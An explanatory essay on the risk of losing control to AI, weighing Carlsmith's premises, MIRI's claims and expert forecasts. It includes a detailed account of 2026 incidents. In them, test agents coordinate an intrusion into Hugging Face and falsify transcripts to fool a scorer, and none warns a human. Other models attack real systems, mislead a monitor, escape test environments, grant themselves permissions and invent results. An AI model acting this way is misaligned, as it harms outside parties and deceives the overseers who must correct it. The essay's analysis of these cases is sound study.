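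Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that the number of goals makes no difference. Suppose a superintelligence wants works of art, mathematical proofs and computer chips. It needs only 1,000 units of resources to get all the art and proofs it wants, but it always wants more chips. With 2,000 units, it uses half for chips. With a billion, it uses 99.9999 per cent for chips. At that scale, its effect on the world is almost the same as if it wanted only chips.

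Yudkowsky's calculation is correct for a system that only adds up what it values and maximises the total. The result changes if the system also cares about leaving people in possession of the Earth, which might use only a small share of the resources it could obtain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that countries seek power without destroying every rival, partly because they may place at least a modest value on foreigners' welfare. The system may also follow rules about means, such as never taking control of a computer without permission. Carlsmith's third premise concerns whether training can instil such motives firmly enough, and Yudkowsky's calculation doesn't settle that.

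Another answer to Amodei is that models' motives may be messy today because their abilities are limited, and may become more orderly as they improve. He accepts part of this, noting that models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to complete longer tasks. He also defends a more modest argument for concern, which is that models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and as they improve, a few of those behaviours could be both persistent and destructive. For example, a model might mistake the real world for a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else.

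Amodei heads a company that sells these models, so he has a reason to reject the view that disaster is the natural result of building them. Still, his modest version of the argument is easier to defend than the one he criticises. It rests only on the observation that developers cannot yet predict what they will get, not on a theory of what all intelligent agents want. But it gives less reason to expect a bid for power rather than some smaller kind of harm.

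### Whether people could still stop them

Carlsmith estimated a 40 per cent chance that, if AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, the harm would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The estimate was not higher largely because people react to disasters. After serious nuclear accidents, several countries built fewer reactors. Countries have also mostly avoided human cloning, for ethical reasons more than technical ones. If an AI system seized a power network, governments that had resisted even mild regulation might ban a whole class of systems within weeks.

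Franzen (2026), a journalist, adds in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that people would have other powerful AI systems on their side. This is plausible if many organisations have systems of similar ability and at least some of them are reliable. It is less reassuring if the defenders' systems come from the same few companies and share the same faults.

Carlsmith gives three main ways correction could fail. AI might improve so fast that people learned each lesson too late. Safe methods might make systems slower or more expensive, so that careful companies and countries fell behind careless ones. And a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well for years because an open attempt to take power would fail, then act once some other crisis had weakened its opponents. A stalemate is also possible if a system made so many copies of itself that people could remove them only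 by shutting down the internet. People might then have to share power with the system, which would still have reason to seek more.

Experience with other technologies is a limited guide here, because a damaged reactor does not hide its faults or resist repair as an AI system might. But the second and third failures require more than a capable system. Either safety measures must put careful developers at a serious disadvantage, or a system must hide its aims from everyone who examines it, including people who use other AI systems to do so.

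### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith was most confident about the last premise, that permanent rule by systems nobody had chosen would be an existential catastrophe. He thought this very probable, but not true by definition. Thorstad cites Bales's argument that some forms of disempowerment fall well short of an existential catastrophe, and notes that some philosophers think even a future without people need not be worse than one with them.

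Franzen expects an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value humanity's survival. Carlsmith considers a similar hope, that all sufficiently intelligent minds discover the same moral truths and act on them. He replies that a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets better, even if it learns what people mean by "good". Intelligence helps a system find ways to reach its goals, but does not guarantee that the system will replace them with better ones.

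He does not claim that humans have a permanent right to rule. He accepts that AI systems may one day deserve moral consideration and that sharing power with them could turn out to be right, but he wants people to make that choice deliberately, with some understanding of what they are doing. Even people who hope for a good future under AI therefore have a reason to avoid losing control by accident.

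### The claim that extinction is the expected result

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares leads as president, makes a much stronger claim. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". This claim is not directly comparable to Carlsmith's estimate, because Carlsmith estimated the chance of one kind of catastrophe by a certain date, while MIRI assumes that someone builds superintelligence and says what would probably follow.

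Even if the first two premises are certain and the last stays at 95 per cent, the middle three must average about 81 per cent for a catastrophe to be more likely than not. Carlsmith gave them 40, 65 and 40. To justify the higher figures, MIRI has to defend several claims that his argument does not depend on.

The argument depends on AI progressing well past human ability. MIRI points out that in about a year AI went from never beating a professional Go player to never losing to one. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player after three days. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. These are good reasons to doubt that progress will stop at the human level, but they are weaker evidence about how fast it will be. A Go program can play millions of games and immediately find out who won, whereas a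 new drug or chip takes months to test.

It also requires that present methods almost always produce the wrong goals, and that those goals be deadly even if they are close to the right ones. The problems with rewards only partly support the first claim, because some alignment training has carried over to situations far from the training material. Yudkowsky's calculation about mixed motives supports the second claim only for a system in which no motive protects people well enough.

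The final premise of MIRI's argument is that people will have little chance to learn from their mistakes. The case for this premise is stronger. A system too weak to overpower anyone has little to gain from trying, so its good behaviour is limited evidence of what a stronger one would do. Engineers usually make machines safe by studying failures, which they could not do after a failure that killed them. However, developers can examine a system's internal activity as well as its behaviour, and can offer it false opportunities to seize power. Such tests are imperfect, partly because models may recognise them, but they can give developers some evidence before a system has a real opportunity.

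Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* takes an intermediate view, arguing that disaster is likely if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. This view is nearly as pessimistic about present methods as MIRI's, but it leaves open how well the countermeasures would work.

### How the form of the argument affects the answer

Carlsmith's division of the argument into six stages may also make the risk look smaller than it is. One commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed that a 5 per cent chance of disaster means 95 per cent confidence that none will happen, which the commenter thought far too high. Multiplying the probabilities of several premises tends to produce such confidence. Someone reluctant to give any premise more than 90 per cent will get at most 53 per cent from six premises and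 35 per cent from ten, even if every premise is practically certain.

People may also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true when judging a later one. When asked whether misaligned systems will cause $1 trillion of damage, they may picture the present world. They should picture a world where alignment has proved difficult and companies have strong reasons to use the systems anyway, because the damage is more likely there. Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, for instance if a company built a dangerous system out of curiosity when there was little money in it.

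*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk* explains that Soares goes further, objecting that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring many events to occur together, when it may be more natural to think of many separate ways to fail. Suppose a good outcome requires the leading company to align its systems, its rivals to do the same, governments to prevent theft, and everyone to keep this up for decades. If each has an 85 per cent chance given the others, all four happen only 52 per cent of the time, and the risk is 48 per cent instead of 5.

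That calculation has the opposite bias, because it treats every failure as fatal. A rival's misaligned system might cause a serious accident that other people contain. The two methods should give the same answer if the probabilities are right, so a large difference means the person using them holds inconsistent beliefs.

In the discussion of the draft, Carlsmith replied that an argument with fewer stages can hide how much has to happen. He tried a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is only a weak check, since he already knew the answer from the longer version.

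Stories can mislead in the other direction. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. The second must be at least as likely, since it includes the first, but the earthquake made the flood easier to imagine. Adding details to an account of an AI takeover can likewise make it more convincing, even though each one makes the whole story less probable. Carlsmith admitted that his own argument felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

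### Where the disagreement now lies

If the first two premises are certain and Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, the result rises from 5 to about 10 per cent. This update is rough, because he chose the other figures for the systems he expected by 2070, not for today's agents, and more recent evidence should change them too. But anyone whose low estimate depended on such systems being far off, or on companies having little reason to build them, now needs a different argument.

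Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the third and fifth premises. The overall probability is about 40 per cent if each is given 80 per cent, and about 0.6 per cent if each is given 10 per cent. The fourth premise matters less to the total because it partly follows from the third. If aligned systems are much harder to build and companies keep using the alternatives, some large failures become likely.

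Researchers have more evidence on the third premise than on the fifth. They can train models, change the training and measure what happens, and they can study agents that have done things nobody wanted. But nobody has yet had to stop a misaligned system that was better than people at strategy and was trying to stay in control. So estimates of how that would go depend on comparisons with reactors, rival countries and board games, each of which lacks an important feature of this case.

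## What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined, without being told to, an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Other AI companies found smaller cases of their own models entering real computer systems without permission. Most of these incidents began as tests, but they show how misaligned agents behave when they reach real systems.

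### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It is based on the agents' messages and on transcripts of their actions and written reasoning.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they exploit software flaws. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. This is impossible in perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, though the test's designers did not intend that. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95 per cent of those that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI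 had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its usual safeguards off. OpenAI has also released that model to the public.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave messages for the others on an internal service they all used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

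The agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of finding one another, so early news reports were wrong to say that they attacked it to steal the answers to the test. Under their instructions, they would fail if they got the flag by any route other than the named flaw, and a paper about ExploitGym led them to think that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check. They put most of their effort into fooling this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could simply have submitted the flags. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that this work did not improve their scores.

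The agents divided the work among themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters. The recruiters were to find agents whose budgets were nearly spent and persuade them to try experiments that might ruin their tasks. Several of these volunteers crashed or ended their runs. Other agents developed ways to falsify their transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases they saw were small trials, and the written reasoning they examined was about deceiving the scorer, not people.

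On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's servers, hoping to find clues about how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage, over 90 per cent joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but one went ahead anyway on the grounds "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, though the same agent had found the credentials and helped to start the attack.

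No agent warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way. Some agents instead raised their concerns with other agents on the message board.

The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder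 had reached OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert that day and found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that the agents tampered with its public models and datasets.

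Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Agents had been leaving one another notes since 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed both the notes and forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised them that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI has since said that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

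### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. The three investigators spent six days on its premises, over three visits, and had seven agreed questions to answer. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they read dated from 7 July or later. These limits excluded the first notes in May, the later attack on OpenAI's network, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

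The findings changed as the investigators got more data. The first set of about 285 transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the agents' activity, and the final set of about 1,300 covered just over 90 per cent. The investigators learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

Many transcripts ran to millions of words, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and may have made its conduct look better than it was. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

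Critics of OpenAI's terms argue that a report is not independent if the company under investigation can edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some want compulsory investigations with powers like those used after air accidents. Wijk and colleagues concede that worry about discouraging companies from letting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Platformer, however, notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail.

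The outline of events is still fairly secure, because Hugging Face had traced the intrusion to an AI system before anyone knew whose it was. The agents' motives are less certain. OpenAI describes the search for solutions as a main cause of the attack, whereas Wijk and colleagues give more weight to the scorer. When their AI assistants classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 seemed focused mainly on the scorer and about 30 on solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. On either account, the agents knew they were attacking an outside company to cheat on a test.

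### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found four incidents, all in security tests by the same outside partner. In each, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target, and its instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access.

| Model | What it did | When it met signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
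| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

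In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the three incidents then known and judged them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had reason to think that nothing they touched was real. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, after researchers tested it by restarting the models from various points in the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but hardly less likely to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

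When Anthropic simulated a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems into accepting that the attack was simulated. But each incident involved a single model working on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

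Not every case resulted from a wrongly configured test. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic says the testers had given it internet access on purpose. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and the company's internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

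METR had collected evidence of such behaviour before the attack on Hugging Face. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, examined the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies that build them. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, and that each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents had escaped from test environments, given themselves extra permissions, invented results and tried to hide what they had done. These incidents show that the problem was not limited to one company or one badly designed test, but not how often agents do such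 things, since nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed.

### Warning shot or failed containment?

A warning shot is an AI incident that does limited harm but reveals a danger while people still have time to act. OpenAI itself uses the term for the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra judges that the attack was more than halfway in severity from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents could sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that the operation might then influence the training of later models. Amodei's fear of a swarm that takes over the internet also came from this incident.

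This reading rests more on how the agents behaved than on the damage they did. They organised themselves, recognised limits and ignored them, and made progress on falsifying the evidence that a human investigator would use. The effort also outlasted individual agents, which handed their notes to successors. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Better isolation would have prevented this attack, but Cotra told Axios that relying on it alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will soon be better at finding weaknesses.

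Others see mainly a failure of containment. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, describes the attack as "more of a containment story than an attacker story", in which ordinary computer security principles still determined the outcome. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* likewise distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI had told a very persistent model to hack something, given it impossible tasks and huge budgets, and removed the usual safeguards. When OpenAI later tested models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's software and instructions, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. On this reading, the agents were pursuing a good score, had no plans beyond the test, and lost their access when people revoked it.

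This second reading describes the agents' aims better. Nothing in the evidence suggests that they wanted freedom or power for its own sake, and "halfway to takeover" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure it. But the behaviour arose more easily than this reading implies. The first notes in May came from agents working on ordinary training tasks. One of these agents needed a protein database file it could not reach. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. Agents with narrow aims can still do harm if they will attack other people's computers for a test score.

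Albergotti (2026) concludes in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that people cannot count on friendly AI to protect them from hostile AI. This is supported by the fact that 1,200 agents stayed silent, and by Sol's lenient reading of the transcripts. But Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. AI therefore seems to have been useful for defence when it worked for the victim, although it was poor at reporting attackers it worked alongside.

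### What the incidents add to the argument

On Stix and colleagues' scale, the attack on Hugging Face was almost certainly a deviation. If it had cost $100 million, to take an illustrative figure, it would score 54, below the 62 at which bounded loss of control begins. The attack also doesn't meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents on any day in July if it had understood what they were doing. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop failed at its first step, sensing what was happening.

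The incidents leave little doubt about the first two premises of Carlsmith's argument. The agents made long plans and acted on the knowledge that more access would give them more options. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and teamwork because these traits make an agent useful, which is the kind of incentive Carlsmith had in mind.

The incidents of 2026 only partly support the third premise, that aligned systems are much harder to build. OpenAI had tried for years to stop this sort of cheating and had not eliminated it, and Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how reckless Mythos 5 could be. However, the newer Claude models did better, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. The incidents show that companies will run misaligned models in tests with too little supervision, but they are weaker evidence that companies would give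 such models important work.

The attack also resembled the power-seeking in the fourth premise, though on a smaller scale. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a general interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, beyond what was immediately useful for their own tasks. Thorstad and others had doubted that theory alone could show that capable agents pursue instrumental goals without being told to. The sample is good evidence that they sometimes do, but not that they would go as far as disempowering humanity.

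The agents' attitude to their own survival fits the theory less well. Several gave up their runs after others told them that the results would help hundreds, though some thought they had already failed and so had little to lose. Even so, an aim that many copies share may not depend on any one of them surviving, and a developer who tests only whether a single agent resists shutdown could miss this.

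The fifth premise, that people would fail to stop the harm from growing, remains the least tested. People did react in some ways, as Carlsmith had expected. OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold, and Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day it found signs of trouble. But OpenAI took ten weeks from the first note between agents to recognise what was going on, and restarted its tests in the middle of that period. It was this slow even though the agents wrote in more or less readable English and made little effort to hide from people. If the agents had tried as hard to fool OpenAI's staff as they did to fool a scorer that wasn't there, the investigators might have had far less written evidence.

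## How likely it is and how bad it would be

After the incidents of 2026, few people doubt that AI agents will sometimes cause unintended harm. The likelihood of a permanent loss of control is much harder to estimate, and it depends on the period considered, since today's models might be safe while some later model is not. How bad the result would be is a separate question, because people could lose control and still survive, or even live well.

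### The risk from today's models

Anthropic rates the risk from its own models in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models of summer 2025 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic still rated the risk very low in February 2026 but raised the rating to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August rating covers the period to 15 July.

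Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across most of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist. If, for illustration, "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance of misalignment that the safeguards would not contain is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8 per cent. That is not low for a global catastrophe, so the rating also depends on the models being unable to cause one, or unlikely to try.

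In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This makes the low rating weaker evidence, since Anthropic might have reached the same one if its models had been more dangerous. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the researchers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

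The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risks from automating AI research and drew on much more of the company's private data. The evaluators again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

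The evidence therefore supports a low risk from one company's models in July, but the reason for that conclusion weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic has since released newer models. There is also no established method for repeating the assessment, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still list assessing loss-of-control risk among their research priorities.

### Forecasts for the coming decades

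Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was one of two internal reviewers of the company's 2025 report. In September 2026 he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he wrote this after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The risk could be low now and high within ten years if models improve quickly and alignment does not keep up.

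Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the best-known survey of AI researchers in late 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15 per cent of those they approached. They gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the main question.

| Event in the question | Median | Mean |
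|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI (no time limit) | 10% | 19% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The last row describes a narrower event than the first, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median answer was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as the earthquake did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Many respondents therefore had no settled probability in mind, and the wording of the question helped shape their answers.

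More recent surveys differ in what they measure. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a policy preference, which someone could hold whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

The most detailed recent forecasts come from a panel that answers new questions every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for May and June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. It considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and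 physical tasks.

In September the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models a similar question. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the models' median answers alongside the experts' overall figures.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe on this scale | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
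| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The slow scenario already looks out of date, because AI agents can complete a week's work and AI has settled famous problems in mathematics. The experts' figures for the rapid-progress scenario therefore deserve more weight than their overall figures, although that scenario also requires great progress in physical work.

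The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 70 per cent. The experts therefore considered a serious AI disaster about 30 times as likely as a global catastrophe. Some panellists expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. This resembles the disagreement over Carlsmith's fifth premise, which is about whether people could stop the harm from growing.

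The AI models learned from text that includes other people's estimates, so their forecasts are not an independent check on the experts. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark by July, but forecasters can score well on short-term questions without being good at predicting a catastrophe decades away. The models' answers for 2050 also varied, from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

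Many of the researchers who have spoken publicly give much higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has served as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

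Paul Christiano, who helped develop the use of human feedback in training language models, has warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November he was predicting very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). This does not mean he thinks a takeover within a year is more likely than not.

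### Why the numbers cannot simply be averaged

The forecasts concern different events. Hubinger's covers only the death of everyone, so a disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count. The expert panel's would include that disaster but not a bloodless takeover. Both could include deaths from misuse that involved no loss of control, for example if terrorists used AI to design a virus.

Such differences are easily lost when people repeat the numbers. Dario Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction, a dictatorship or a terrible war. The Forecasting Research Institute reports this as a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

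The estimates cover different periods too: Hubinger's covers ten years, the panel's longest runs to 2100, and Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent runs to 2070. But differences in the event and the period do not explain all the disagreement. Hubinger's figure for everyone dying within ten years is at least five times the panel's overall figure for a tenth of humanity dying by 2050. His event is more extreme and has less time to happen, so he and the typical panellist must disagree about how great the risk is.

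*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an older attempt to resolve a disagreement of this kind, in which 22 forecasters and experts discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent, and neither moved much towards the other. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is √(0.2 × 0.0012), or about 1.5 per cent. Neither average shows which group is right. The groups were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent, when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes that included large falls in population and very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage, and in what form.

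The respondents are also self-selected. People who fear AI are more likely to go into safety research and publish an estimate, while people who dismiss the risk may never do either. Staff at AI companies have reasons to overstate the risk, which makes their product sound powerful, and to understate it, which helps keep regulators away. Researchers also read one another's work, so ten similar estimates may amount to only two or three independent opinions.

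Nobody has a track record on this question. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.1 per cent. If the decade passes without extinction, the first will have given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second 99.9 per cent, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.11, which is very weak evidence. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. A good record on other questions is only slightly informative about accuracy on this one. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it that year. Experts in the field gave it a higher chance, but still less than 10 per cent.

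Even careful surveyors can misread their own results. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, one question asked respondents to predict other people's later judgments. The institute revised its report after critics explained that these predictions were not the same as probabilities of the events themselves.

In *The problem with P(doom)* (short for "probability of doom"), the journalist and economist Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging such estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, because people can check them and may learn something from them about larger losses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further, arguing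 that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy because there are no comparable past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

They are right that a government should not treat 5 per cent as a measurement. But a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how much caution the danger justifies, and it will rely on a rough estimate to do so, even if nobody writes it down. The evidence does not support an estimate close to zero, which would require confidence that people will contain systems more capable than any they have yet faced. Nor does it support one close to 100 per cent, which would require nearly all of MIRI's claims about present methods to be true.

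### Would loss of control mean extinction?

In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano gave separate probabilities for outcomes of different severity, while warning that his numbers were unstable. He gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most people would die because of one within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete. On these figures, about half of takeovers would kill most people in that period. He also gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years. His "probability of doom" could therefore be quoted as 11, 22 or 46 per cent, depending on which outcome is meant.

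A recoverable disaster could still be the worst event in history. If it killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people would die. But the survivors could rebuild, as Europeans did after the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. Extinction would kill about ten times as many people and leave nobody to rebuild.

It is harder to judge how bad survival without power would be, because it could mean anything from comfort to confinement in a small reserve that the AI could close at any time. People might also lose power gradually, and most of them might live through it. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are still too unreliable for a sudden takeover, but that companies will make them reliable by rebuilding human work around them, which is more likely to cause harm. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've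 never heard of* quotes a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

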